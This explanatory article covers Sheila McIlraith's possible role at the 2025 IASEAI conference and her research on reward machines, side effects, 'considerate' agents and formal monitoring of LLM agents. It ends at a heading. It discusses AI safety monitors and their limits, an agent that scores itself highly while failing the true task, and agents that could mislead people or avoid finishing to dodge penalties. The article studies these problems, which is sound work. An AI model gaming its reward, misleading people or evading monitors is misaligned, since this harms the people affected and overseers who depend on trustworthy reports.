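# Sheila McIlraith and the 2025 IASEAI conference on safe and ethical AI

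## What was the IASEAI conference, and what is known of McIlraith's part in it?

Sheila McIlraith is a professor of computer science at the University of Toronto. She studies how AI systems choose sequences of actions and how people can tell such systems what they want. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is a nonprofit whose president is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The association held its first conference, IASEAI '25, in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025. McIlraith's research closely matches the conference's subjects, but written accounts of the conference do not establish whether she took part.

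According to McIlraith's CV, she earned her doctorate at Toronto in 1997 under Raymond Reiter, a pioneer of logic-based AI. She then worked at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory and at Stanford, returned to Toronto in 2003 and became a full professor in 2012. She first worked on knowledge representation, which means writing facts and rules in a form that a program can reason with. A 2001 article that applied it to web services became the most cited paper in the first 25 years of the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. She later moved into machine learning, where in 2018 she and her students introduced reward machines, a way of writing an agent's reward as a small state machine. She has published papers on side effects since 2021, and her homepage now lists AI safety and alignment among her research areas.

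She became research lead of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society in 2020 and an associate director in 2021. According to her University of Toronto biography, she also heads the standing committee of AI100 (the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence), a long-running Stanford project that commissions reports on the state of the field, and sits on the Research Council of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Both appointments date from 2025. She had already served on a panel about the long-term future of AI in 2008 and 2009, for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society. At Toronto she co-leads a program that puts ethics teaching into computer science courses, with nearly 10,000 enrollments a year.

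### The conference

The association incorporated as a nonprofit in November 2024, barely three months before it met in Paris. CDAC Network, a humanitarian organization that has since joined the association, traces the association's origin to the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Cooperation on AI governance lost momentum after that summit, and in May 2024 Russell became chair of a steering committee that wanted to create a worldwide civil-society voice for safe and ethical AI. The association works on the technical foundations of provably safe AI and argues for enforceable rules that go beyond industry self-regulation.

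The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organization, hosted the conference at its La Muette headquarters in Paris. OECD's *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025) said a program and a livestream would be available on the association's website. An OECD event listing described the conference as free, but Civic Tech Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* explains that participation was by invitation only and that people applied with a statement of interest or an abstract for a talk or poster. CDAC Network writes of "thousands of participants", which presumably includes people who watched online.

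The main speakers came from unusually different places. ICT4Peace, an organization that attended, lists among them:

- Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks;
- Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind;
- the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the journalist Maria Ressa, both Nobel laureates;
- Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face;
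- Kate Crawford, who spoke on AI and sustainability;
- Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who spoke on red lines for keeping control of AI;
- Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations envoy on technology.

Russell gave the closing statement. Besides the plenary sessions, the conference had tracks on global coordination, safety engineering, manipulation, alignment, interpretability and the control of real systems. McIlraith's papers would have suited at least three of those tracks.

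The fullest report of the talks from outside her institute is SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025). An attendee who builds an AI product for caregivers published it three days after the conference. The report describes a central debate over whether to pursue artificial general intelligence or "tool AI", constrained systems that extend what people can do. Bengio and Tegmark argued for tools, and Tegmark wanted regulators to inspect the most advanced models before release, much as they inspect new drugs. Mitchell went further and said that developers should not build fully autonomous agents at all. Stiglitz, who spoke about markets, doubted that regulation could ever be more than imperfect: "Getting alignment is essentially impossible." Benjamin Hilton of the British government's AI Safety Institute presented safety cases, a method from high-risk industries in which a developer gives a structured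 argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI* counts more than 40 talks and describes three contributions by people with ties to the institute. Hinton, who sits on its advisory board, gave his keynote remotely. He argued that large language models handle meaning much as brains do, but have one great advantage because copies of a model can share what they learn far faster than any two people can. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and an affiliate of the institute, spoke on a panel about strategic foresight. She argued that nobody yet knows which limits to set for AI, and that governments should not wait to know them before building the legal capacity to act.

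The third contribution is the closest to McIlraith's own work. Evi Micha, a former graduate affiliate, spoke on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a system on people's comparisons between pairs of its answers. The usual statistical model, Bradley-Terry-Luce, assigns each answer a score *r* and assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability *e*^*r*(A) / (*e*^*r*(A) + *e*^*r*(B)). Training adjusts the scores to fit the comparisons, and the scores then serve as the system's reward. Because the comparisons come from many people who disagree, fitting one set of scores to them is in effect a voting rule. Micha showed that this rule violates basic principles of social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions, and proposed other rules for learning the reward.

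On the last day, the association issued a ten-point call to action to lawmakers, academics and the public, drawing on the research and discussions of the two days. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the demands included recognizing how significant the new developments in AI are, preventing the institutional and social disruption that AI could cause, and increasing publicly funded research. The institute also quotes Russell, who called the development of highly capable AI "likely to be the biggest event in human history" and said that the world had to make sure it was not the last one.

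The conference was deliberately timed so that its call to action would reach the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments and companies that opened in Paris on 10 February. There is little sign that it did. An attendee writing for the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group that favored regulation, observed in *IASEAI '25* (2025) that the conference had mostly gathered people already committed to AI safety, while the summit exposed how divided everyone else was. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the summit's pledges, and Vice President JD Vance warned there that too much regulation could "strangle" AI development.

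### McIlraith's part

McIlraith's name does not appear in any of these accounts, which include two notices from the OECD and others from ICT4Peace, SCTY, the Center for AI Policy and her own institute. They contain no evidence that she gave a talk, took part in a session or panel, co-authored a paper or attended.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's omission is the most telling, because its article is about the institute's presence in Paris and McIlraith is an associate director of the institute. The article mentions Micha, a former affiliate who gave one of more than 40 talks. It also mentions a 2024 paper in *Science* on extreme risks from AI and names Hinton and Hadfield as co-authors, but not McIlraith, who co-wrote it too. If she had given a keynote or sat on a plenary panel, it would be odd for the article to leave her out.

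The argument goes little further than that, because the article is presented as a set of highlights and could easily have left out a poster, a paper presented by a student, or someone who spent two days in the audience. The other accounts are no more complete. SCTY names 29 people but omits Hinton, who gave a keynote. ICT4Peace concentrates on the main speakers and mentions neither Hadfield nor Micha. SCTY is also unreliable on details. It places Hadfield at the University of Toronto and the panel's moderator, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, at a "Global Institute for Ethical AI", while the Schwartz Reisman Institute lists them at Johns Hopkins and Carnegie Mellon. If such a source doesn't name someone, that is only weak evidence that they were absent.

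McIlraith's CV lists her refereed conference and workshop papers into the second half of 2025, and none are from IASEAI. This is evidence against a formally published conference paper, but a list of papers would not include a talk or a panel appearance. Toryn Klassen, her co-author on most of the side-effects work, lists no IASEAI item either, but the newest entries on Klassen's page date from 2024, so it would be unlikely to include one.

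So far, the association's later publications do not connect McIlraith to it. The Proceedings of IASEAI Conference, dated 15 July 2026, contain 58 items, and neither she nor Klassen is an author of any of the 25 papers on pages 369 to 723. Those papers are in alphabetical order by first author, with no McIlraith between Locherer and Mengesha. The earlier pages could still include a paper from her group, since she is usually listed last, after her students, and a paper with Klassen as first author would appear there. In any case, a paper from 2026 would not show who was in Paris in February 2025.

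The written accounts do not confirm that McIlraith took part. If she did, a short talk in one of the tracks, a poster or simple attendance seems more likely than a headline role. The official program and the livestream recordings could settle the question, and ICT4Peace gives web addresses for both.

McIlraith's clearest link to the conference is that five of its speakers (Bengio, Dragan, Hadfield, Hinton and Russell) had co-written the *Science* paper with her the year before. This makes it plausible that she was invited, but it is not evidence that she attended.

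A transcript survives of a talk McIlraith gave on AI safety at a different event. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, dated 9 December 2023, McIlraith (2023) asked how a reinforcement learning agent can learn to act safely when its objective may be incomplete. The talk came fourteen months before the Paris meeting and is not evidence of anything she may have said there.

### Objectives, values and side effects

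A household robot illustrates that question. Suppose its job is to carry dirty cups from the living room to the kitchen. Its designer gives it 10 points for each cup that arrives and deducts 1 point for every step it takes, so that it won't dawdle. This scoring rule is the robot's *objective*, and engineers call such a rule a reward function.

In *reinforcement learning* the designer does not program the route. The robot tries things out, at first more or less at random, and shifts toward the actions that have brought in the most points. To do this well it has to look beyond the next point. The first step toward the kitchen costs 1 point and earns nothing, and it is worth taking only because of what comes later. Many learning methods therefore estimate a *value function*, which gives, for every situation the robot can be in, the total future reward that it can expect from there. In symbols,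 the value of a situation *s* is

V(*s*) = E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …]

where *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E stands for the average over whatever chance may bring, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ set to 1, all rewards count equally and the sums are easy.

Suppose the robot is standing by the sofa with a cup. The direct way to the kitchen takes four steps and crosses a white rug, while the way around the rug takes six. The direct way is worth 10 − 4 = 6 points and the detour 10 − 6 = 4, so the value of standing by the sofa is 6 for a robot that acts as well as it can. The value rises to 7 after one step onto the rug, because only three steps remain, but falls to 5 after one step along the detour, so a robot that has learned these values crosses the rug every time.

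Now suppose the robot's wheels are muddy. It leaves a brown track across the rug, delivers the cup and collects its full 6 points. The robot hasn't malfunctioned, but the designer left the rug, which the owner cares about, out of the scoring rule. An objective with this kind of gap is an *underspecified objective*. The mud is a *side effect*, a change the robot made while pursuing its objective that wasn't part of the objective. Some side effects are harmless, but in her 2023 talk McIlraith was concerned with the negative ones, which she defined as undesirable changes that the explicit objective allows.

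Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, described the same risk in automated planning, where a program works out its whole sequence of actions in advance from a model of the world instead of learning what to do by trial and error. Engineers have long watched for plans that fail to reach their goal, but plans that reach it and do damage on the way have been studied much less. Checking whether the goal was met will not catch that damage.

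The obvious fix is to add the rug to the objective. If the designer deducts 5 points for mud on the rug, the direct way is worth 6 − 5 = 1 point and the detour is still worth 4, so the robot takes the detour. But the detour runs past the dog's water bowl, which the scoring rule doesn't cover.

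## Why is it hard to specify what an AI system should do?

The designer could add the water bowl to the scoring rule, and then the next thing the robot knocks over, but this only covers damage that somebody foresaw or that has already happened. McIlraith and her co-authors regard such gaps as normal for agents that act over many steps. In *Be Considerate* (2022), Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues write that objectives are "often underspecified or incomplete" and that this "gives discretion to the acting agent". Unlike a tactful employee, the agent uses that discretion only to improve its score, as the muddy robot did when it took the highest-scoring route.

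In the abstract of an undated seminar, *Can 'being considerate' lead to safer AI?*, McIlraith warns of "undesirable or even catastrophic outcomes". In her 2023 talk, she gave the extreme example of a robot that goes to Starbucks for coffee and kills everyone in the queue because nothing in its objective forbids it. The example comes from Stuart Russell, whom Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) credit in their slides for *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*.

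*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* lists six reasons why people leave so much out when they tell a system what to do. The simplest is that someone who tells a robot to cross a room may not think of the vase in its way. Several others arise when the person did not build the model of the world that the system plans with. They may misunderstand its terms (how small must an object be to count as "small"?) or not know which terms exist. The model may have no term for the thing they care about, or may wrongly treat the damage as impossible. Finally, people without training may expect the system to fill the gaps with common sense, as another person would. The paper suggested in 2022 that instructions in ordinary language might strengthen this expectation, and such instructions are now the usual way to direct an AI agent. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes programming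 these agents as "implicit, probabilistic, and only partially specified".

A mistaken belief can do as much harm as an omission. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) imagine an agent that can press one of two switches and then can't act again. One switch leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor has to reward one of the two presses but confuses the switches, so the reward that would lead the agent to safety looks wrong and the supervisor rewards the unsafe press instead. They conclude that there may be no single "true" reward function to recover, and propose that the agent infer what outcome the person expected and ask questions when it is unsure.

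### Reward machines

Even when designers know exactly what they want, some objectives are hard to write down because they depend on the order of events. Suppose a robot should fetch coffee and deliver it to an office, but its reward depends only on the square where it stands. The office square then gives the same reward whether or not the robot is carrying coffee. If that reward is 1 point, the robot can collect it empty-handed, and if it is zero, a delivery earns nothing. Giving *a* points at the coffee station and *b* at the office doesn't help either, because a robot that visits the office first and the coffee station second still collects *a* + *b*, the same as one that delivers the coffee.

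McIlraith's main technical answer is the reward machine, which keeps track of what has happened so far. The fullest account is *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020; published in a journal in 2022). A reward machine has a finite set of states, including one starting state and usually some terminal states that end the task. One rule gives the next state and another gives the reward, both based on the current state and the events that have just occurred.

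The events come from a separate component, the *labelling function*. For each step it takes in where the robot was, what it did and where it ended up, and it returns the events that occurred, such as "coffee", "office" or "plant". The coffee errand is the paper's own running example, except that the robot there has to avoid unspecified "decorations". It needs two working states:

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
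| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No coffee yet | Steps on a plant | End | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Reaches the coffee station | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Anything else, including reaching the office | No coffee yet | 0 |
| Has coffee | Steps on a plant | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | Anything else | Has coffee | 0 |

The robot now bases its choices on its position and the machine's state. Given both, the reward no longer depends on earlier history, so ordinary reinforcement learning works again. Suppose the robot is one step from the office, the coffee station is four steps away in the other direction, and γ is 0.9. If the robot has coffee, the value of its square is 1. Without coffee, it needs nine steps (four to the station, four back and one more to the office), so the value of the same square is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

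The table also shows that a precise specification can easily fail to capture what its author meant. A robot that steps on a plant loses only its chance of earning the point. If plants block every route to the coffee, the robot earns 0 whatever it does, so it has no reason to avoid them. An author who means "never" would have to add a penalty for stepping on a plant.

Reward machines can express sequences, loops, conditions and tasks whose parts can be done in any order, and software can translate objectives from several other formal languages into them. Because they have finitely many states, they cannot keep an open-ended count, such as how often the robot has visited a room. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which McIlraith wrote with Giovanni Varricchione and others, overcomes this limit by adding a stack, a memory that can grow during the task.

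### Faster learning

The original case for reward machines was mostly that they help agents learn faster. Learning methods usually treat the reward as a black box that the agent can only learn about by trial and error. But somebody has to program the reward, so Toro Icarte and colleagues asked why the agent shouldn't have access to the program.

If the robot enters the office without coffee, an ordinary learner finds out only that this earned nothing. With the table, the learning algorithm can also work out that the same step would have earned 1 point in the other state, where the robot has coffee, and train on that imagined experience. By the time the robot first finds coffee, it has already made progress in learning to deliver it. A second method splits the task into subtasks, one for each move between machine states, and learns them separately. It tends to be quick but shortsighted, so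 the robot may go to the nearest coffee station even when another would make the whole trip shorter.

In the paper's experiments, both methods beat a standard learner that knew the machine's current state but made no other use of its structure. On four office errands, over 60 runs, imagined experience quickly led to optimal behavior, while the subtask method learned faster at first but ended up with worse behavior. The gap was much wider in a Minecraft-like world with sparser rewards. In another test, a simulated running robot had to go back and forth between two points. It completed about nine laps per attempt with imagined experience and about six with subtasks, while the standard learner was still no better than random after 30 million steps and more than three days of computing. On a second running task, with a chain of waypoints, the subtask method did best and imagined experience was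 unreliable. Both methods also need more computation per step.

A profile by Vollick (2023), *Sheila McIlraith, Vector Institute*, credits McIlraith and her students with first showing that agents learn faster by exploiting the structure of language, work that won the 2023 IJCAI-JAIR Best Paper Prize. McIlraith was still making the wider case in a March 2026 talk at Queen's University, *How (formal) language can help AI agents learn, plan, and remember*. These are solid results about learning, but they provide little evidence about safety. The researchers wrote the machines and gave the agents event labels that were always correct. They did not test whether people forget less when they write an objective in this form.

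### When the labels are wrong

A real robot has to recognize coffee, plants and red lights through cameras and other sensors, and it will sometimes be wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of such errors in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*. In their simplest example, a mining robot must dig up gold and bring it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. Suppose the robot estimates a 30% chance that one square contains gold. If its software treats each dig there as an independent 30% chance, the estimated chance that it has found gold after *k* digs is 1 − 0.7^*k*, which is 51% after two digs and 97% after ten. But the square either yields gold every time or never does, so digging again shouldn't raise the estimate. Robots trained with this method learned to dig in the same place repeatedly.

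Other simulated robots failed in ways that would matter more in the real world. One had only a forward-facing camera and lost points for running red lights. When its software treated the detector's best guess as fact, it often drove through the intersection in reverse, which kept the light out of the camera's view. A cleaning robot often stayed in the foyer while its estimated probability that the kitchen was clean rose toward 100%.

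The remedy was to train a model that estimates the machine's current state from the robot's whole history, so that repeated errors aren't counted as independent evidence. An agent using this model performed about as well as one with perfect labels. But the model has to be trained for a specific task, and it has few examples of rare events to learn from. Researchers are still working on the problem, for example in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), a paper from November.

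The 2024 method also relied on correct rewards during training. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, July 2025), which McIlraith co-authored, removes that requirement. The agent first learns to recognize events from a fixed set of labelled recordings. A person can then write any task defined by those events as a reward machine, and the agent practices it, using its own event detectors to calculate its reward.

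Since rewards can be very rare, the agent also needs some measure of progress. Five events, such as "red" and "triangle", can form more than four billion logical conditions, far too many to learn a value function for each. The agent learns only ten, one for each event and one for its absence, and combines them. It uses the lower of the two values for "red and triangle" and the higher for "red or triangle". The combined estimates are rough, since a red circle and a green triangle nearby would make a red triangle seem close when there is none. The method adds these estimates to the reward in a way that leaves the best behavior for the task unchanged, so such errors should mainly slow learning.

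The agent learned to visit colored objects in a set order while avoiding triangles. It scored a perfect 1.00, compared with about −0.84 for agents that imitated the recordings. In a simulated robotics task, it learned to pick up three boxes in sequence, although no recording showed the robot handling more than one. It was less reliable at finding and lifting a green box that might be in a closed drawer, scoring 0.61 out of a possible 1. A rival method that learned to predict the reward for each task directly shows the danger of letting an agent score itself. In the robotics tasks, its behavior scored highly by its own predictions but almost nothing by the true measure.

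Language models can now also do much of the writing. Li and colleagues showed that ChatGPT-4o and o3 could turn plain-English descriptions of rewards into reward machines, and *ARM-FM* (2025) uses foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) to do the same. This saves labor, but if the English description doesn't mention the plants, there is no reason to expect the reward machine to include them. Formal language removes ambiguity about how events combine, but it can't determine what counts as "stepping on a plant" or add events that the author never considered. For example, a robot that perfectly follows the table for the coffee task could still run over a laptop cable.

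### Checking and monitoring

Formal specifications have an advantage over informal wishes because software can check behavior against them. McIlraith discussed this on 8 July 2026 in a keynote at FSE, a software engineering conference in Montreal. The abstract of *Towards Building Safer AI Systems* (2026) cites decades of experience with formal methods and safety-critical systems, and lists five areas where it could help: "synthesis, to verification, testing, auditing, and monitoring". Synthesis means generating a system from its specification, and verification means proving that a system meets it. Testing tries particular cases, auditing examines the records afterwards, and monitoring checks the system as it runs.

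The abstract reports no results, but a paper from two weeks earlier reports some for auditing and monitoring. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) write rules in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. One of their examples is a customer-service agent that must not ship a product until payment is confirmed. After every step, a language model labels what has happened, and an algorithm rewrites the rule to state what remains to be satisfied. The rule stays the same until there is a payment or a shipment. Once payment is confirmed, the rule is permanently satisfied, but if the product ships first, the algorithm reports a violation and the steps that led to it.

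This division of labor worked better than asking a language model to judge the whole record. In three simulated environments, small models that only labelled events matched or beat much larger models acting as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. In a separate test, smaller models began to lose accuracy when two related events were about ten steps apart. The strongest models handled gaps of up to 1,000 steps under a simple rule but lost accuracy when the rule was complex.

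The monitor can also step in before the agent breaks a rule. It samples possible continuations to estimate how likely a violation is in the next three steps. If the risk is too high, it can choose the safest of five possible outputs, remind the agent of the rule, or hand the step to a copy of the model instructed only to obey the rules. At least one of these methods reduced violations for every model in every environment, without a significant loss in performance.

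Other researchers have had similar success with real software. *VIGIL* (2026) checks the add-on "skills" of AI agents against formal rules. It caught 95.8% of violations, and about one in ten of its alarms was false. It also found 34 confirmed violations. One was a defect in an NVIDIA specification, which the maintainer has acknowledged, so monitoring can sometimes expose a mistake in the rules themselves.

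The monitor cannot check every kind of promise. If a company must "eventually" pay an invoice, no finite record can prove a violation because the payment might still come later, so the rule needs a deadline. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the monitor's verdicts are correct if the labels are perfect, but they acknowledge that labelling can introduce errors and that it may be hard to list everything worth labelling. They also warn that overconfidence in monitoring could lead companies to deploy unsafe systems.

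Some harms are not covered by any rule because nobody thought to write one. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* suggested that monitors should track an agent's side effects as well as its progress toward the goal. But almost everything an agent does has side effects, so such a monitor would need a way to tell which ones are harmful without a list of harms to check against.

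## How can an AI system avoid harmful side effects?

One way to manage without a list of harms is to discourage the agent from changing much at all. Most early work on side effects took this route. The designer leaves the original reward alone and subtracts a penalty:

new reward = original reward − λ · *d*(actual situation, baseline)

The baseline is a situation to compare against, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The function *d* measures how far the agent has departed from the baseline, and λ sets how heavily the departure counts. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) shows that most proposals fit this pattern. Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2019, measures how many situations the agent can no longer reach. For example, a robot that breaks a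 vase can no longer reach any situation in which the vase is whole. Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives the agent a set of extra goals, which may be random, and penalizes it for changing how well it could pursue them. Krakovna's group later replaced the penalty with a bonus for staying able to complete possible future tasks.

All three methods measure what the agent itself can still do, so they protect people only as far as their needs and abilities resemble the agent's. If a tall robot puts the salt on the top shelf, it can easily get the salt down again, so none of the methods detects the problem for the shorter person who cooks next.

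### Being considerate

*Be Considerate*, by Alizadeh Alamdari, McIlraith and colleagues, shifts the focus to other people's futures and treats a side effect as negative if it reduces their wellbeing or their agency, meaning their ability to do what they set out to do. McIlraith's abstract for her seminar *Can 'being considerate' lead to safer AI?* at the Schwartz Reisman Institute adds that an agent may sometimes have a moral or legal obligation to take others into account.

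In the paper's setting, one agent learns and finishes a task, and then other people or machines use the same space. These later users have fixed habits and do not adapt to the agent. This choice was deliberate. McIlraith explained in her 2023 talk that an agent can't compel people to cooperate, and that people aren't always rational when they do.

Until its last step, the agent receives only its ordinary reward, multiplied by a constant α₁. At the last step it also receives a bonus that depends on the situation it leaves behind:

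*r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = α₁ · *r*₁(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(*V*) · *V*(*s*′)

- *s* is the situation before the agent's last action *a*, and *s*′ is the situation after it.
- *r*₁ is the agent's original reward.
- *V* is a value function that someone who comes later might have, so *V*(*s*′) is the future reward that this person could expect from the situation the agent leaves.
- P(*V*) is the probability that *V* is the right value function, and Σ adds up the results for all the candidates.
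- α₁ and α₂, the "caring coefficients", set the weight of the agent's own reward and of the others' future.
- γ is the usual discount on later rewards.

The candidates can represent different people, different guesses about one person, or a mixture of the two. If α₁ is 1 and α₂ is 0, the agent has its original reward.

Suppose an agent has finished with a tool. Leaving the tool where it fell earns the agent 10 points, but the next user has to hunt for it and can expect a value of only 2. Putting it back earns the agent 9, and the next user can expect 8. If α₁ is 1 and there is no discounting, leaving the tool is worth 10 + 2α₂ and putting it back is worth 9 + 8α₂, so the agent puts it back if α₂ is more than 1/6.

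If the next user has only a 0.25 probability of coming, the expected values shrink to 0.5 and 2. The agent now compares 10 + 0.5*w* with 9 + 2*w*, so it tidies up only if *w* exceeds 2/3. An agent with a weight of 0.5 would not tidy up in this case, although it would if the next user were certain to come.

The bonus rewards helping as well as avoiding harm. Suppose the agent could also sharpen the tool, which would lower its own reward by another point and raise the next user's value to 12. If that user were certain to come, the agent would sharpen the tool when *w* was above 1/4. Designers who want only to prevent harm can use a second version of the formula, which replaces *V*(*s*′) with the lower of *V*(*s*′) and the value of the starting situation. If the tool was on its hook at the start, with a value of 8, sharpening it adds nothing to the bonus, but leaving it on the floor still lowers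 the bonus by 6*w*. A third version guards against rare disasters by using the lowest value among all the candidates instead of the average.

Another version needs less information. It replaces *V*(*s*′) with 1 if a person could still start a particular task and 0 if not, so the agent gets more reward for leaving more tasks possible. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen and colleagues, uses a similar idea in automated planning and defines negative side effects by how they affect the agency of others.

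### Kitchens, keys and gardens

The main experiments in *Be Considerate* take place in a simulated shared kitchen where every action loses the agent 1 point. They compare the averaging formula, with both coefficients set to 1, against the unmodified reward and a method based on Krakovna's future tasks. That method also rewarded the agent for leaving the kitchen usable, but it assumed that the next user would have the agent's abilities. Each cell in the table shows the agent's extra steps first, then the next user's.

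| Scenario | Unmodified reward | Future tasks, agent's own abilities | Considerate reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salad: an open fridge spoils the food | 0, task impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut: the next cook has an allergy | 0, task impossible | 1, task impossible | 2, 0 |
| Salt: the next cook is short | 0, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies: the next cook needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

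The peanut scenario shows the difference most clearly. An agent without allergies needs only a clean kitchen, so the future-task method took one step to wipe the surfaces. The considerate agent took two steps to disinfect them, but it could do this only because the researchers had told it exactly what the next cook needed. The comparison shows how much that information helps, but little about whether an agent could obtain it. The researchers also ran the future-task method without the baseline in Krakovna's full proposal.

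A second set of experiments varied the weight α₂. In a Minecraft-like world, two agents each had to make a box in a factory that had only one key. With α₂ at 0, the first agent left with the key and the second could not make its box. With a small positive weight, the first agent returned the key, with little or no loss of its own reward. At higher weights it also hauled wood to the factory for the second agent, and the average reward of the two agents fell, because the hauling lowered the first agent's reward more than it raised the second's.

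In a 2021 preprint of the paper, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also let both agents work at the same time. When the learning agent kept the key, it scored −24 and the other scored −123. Returning the key lowered its own score by 1 point and raised the other's to −33, so the total improved from −147 to −58. By the same calculation as for the tool, any weight above 1/90 on the other's score is enough for the learning agent to return the key. Above a weight of 1, the learning agent let the other go first, which only swapped their scores.

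The researchers tested the version based on possible tasks in a building where five others might later need the mail room key. With α₂ at 1, the agent left the key in the nearest room, which only two of them could enter. At 5, it left the key in a room that four could enter, and at 25, it carried the key to the common area, which all five could use.

### What people believe

A person can also be worse off because of what they believe. *Epistemic Side Effects* (McIlraith, Klassen and Alamdari, 2023) extended the method to epistemic side effects, unrequested changes to what others know or believe. An agent can create a false belief by saying something untrue, by acting in a way that onlookers misread, or by secretly changing something so that an old belief becomes false. It can cause ignorance by moving things. Even a true belief can do damage. During a pandemic, a virtual assistant that correctly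 tells someone the mall is open may send them into a crowd of sick people.

The earlier formula can't handle this because it assumes that the next person sees everything. But what people do depends on what they have seen, so the 2023 version replaces *V*(*s*′) with *V*(*h*, *s*′), where *h* is the history of the person's observations.

The team again used a simulated kitchen. A robot took utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, cooked, and had to put everything away. With its unmodified reward, the robot put everything in the cupboard nearest to it, and a person looking for the dishes lost 7 points. A robot that assumed the person could see inside the cupboards put everything in the other one, which would have been more convenient for someone who knew where things were. A person looking for the utensils then lost 1 point. The robot with the new formula gave up 4 points to put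 each item back where the person expected it, and the person lost nothing.

Two other tests involved physical danger. In one, taking the quickest route meant knocking over a "wet floor" sign. Both comparison robots took it, and the person slipped and lost 10 points, while the new robot lost 2 points by going around. In the other, if the robot left a cupboard open, the person saw expired food inside, ate it and fell ill. Only the new robot took the one step needed to close the door.

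The researchers wrote the person's habits by hand, so these results show that the formula works when the robot has a good model of the person, but not how the robot would get one. The formula also penalizes a false belief only if it lowers the person's expected reward. A robot could therefore mislead someone without penalty about a matter that never affects that reward, although many people would object to being misled at all. The researchers treat this as an open problem and propose representing beliefs explicitly.

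### People who want different things

When several people share the kitchen, the agent also has to decide how much weight to give each of them. *Be Considerate* already allowed a separate coefficient for each person. In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) present this as a contribution to pluralistic alignment, the effort to make AI systems serve people with different values. Their example is a university dorm's robot chef, which cleans up after itself, leaves some milk for others and keeps allergens out of the food.

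The paper lists several ways to combine people's interests. The designer could have the agent maximize the welfare of whoever is worst off, give more weight to people who can expect less, or let each group choose a shared value function by vote. The paper recounts the 2022 experiments without adding new ones, and it explicitly leaves open what pluralistic alignment means for agents. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, by Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, suggests that a system could also serve different people's values at different times. This might suit choices that can't be split, such as what a shared robot cooks on a given night.

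### Baselines and weights

Lindner and colleagues raised several objections to impact penalties, and some of them apply to the considerate agent too. One concerns the baseline. "Doing nothing" is a safe baseline for a cleaning robot but not for a car on a highway. A baseline can also give an agent a reason to undo its own work. For example, an agent that has been rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back, because the vase would have fallen without the agent. Turner's method removes this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, but then the agent also has no reason to close the front door after opening it to leave.

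The averaging version of the considerate reward avoids these problems because it has no baseline. The version that only prevents harm needs one, and it uses the situation at the start. This is crude, since the agent loses reward for any deterioration that would have happened anyway. The paper leaves better baselines to future work.

The problem of choosing a weight is harder to avoid. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range of λ can be very narrow, so a designer who lowers it step by step may jump straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. The considerate agent has a similar problem with α₂. In the tool example, the right weight depends on both how likely the next user is and the size of the agent's own reward. If leaving the tool on the floor earned 100 points instead of 10, *w* would have to exceed 15 before the agent put it back. People's rewards may also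 be on different scales, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge is an old philosophical problem. They suggest adjusting the coefficients to compensate but concede that the right values may be hard to find.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) suggests removing this trade-off by making acceptable treatment of others a constraint. The agent can pursue its own objective only through actions that satisfy the constraint. This prevents it from accepting harm in exchange for a large enough reward, although somebody still has to decide what counts as acceptable.

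The paper also identifies another flaw in its considerate reward. The agent receives the bonus only when it finishes, and if the others' expected value is negative, the bonus becomes a penalty that the agent can put off by never finishing. The paper proves that an optimal agent will finish if there is no discounting, every step gives it a negative reward, and finishing is possible. This guarantee doesn't apply to an agent that earns points as it goes.

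### Knowing what others value, and whose values count

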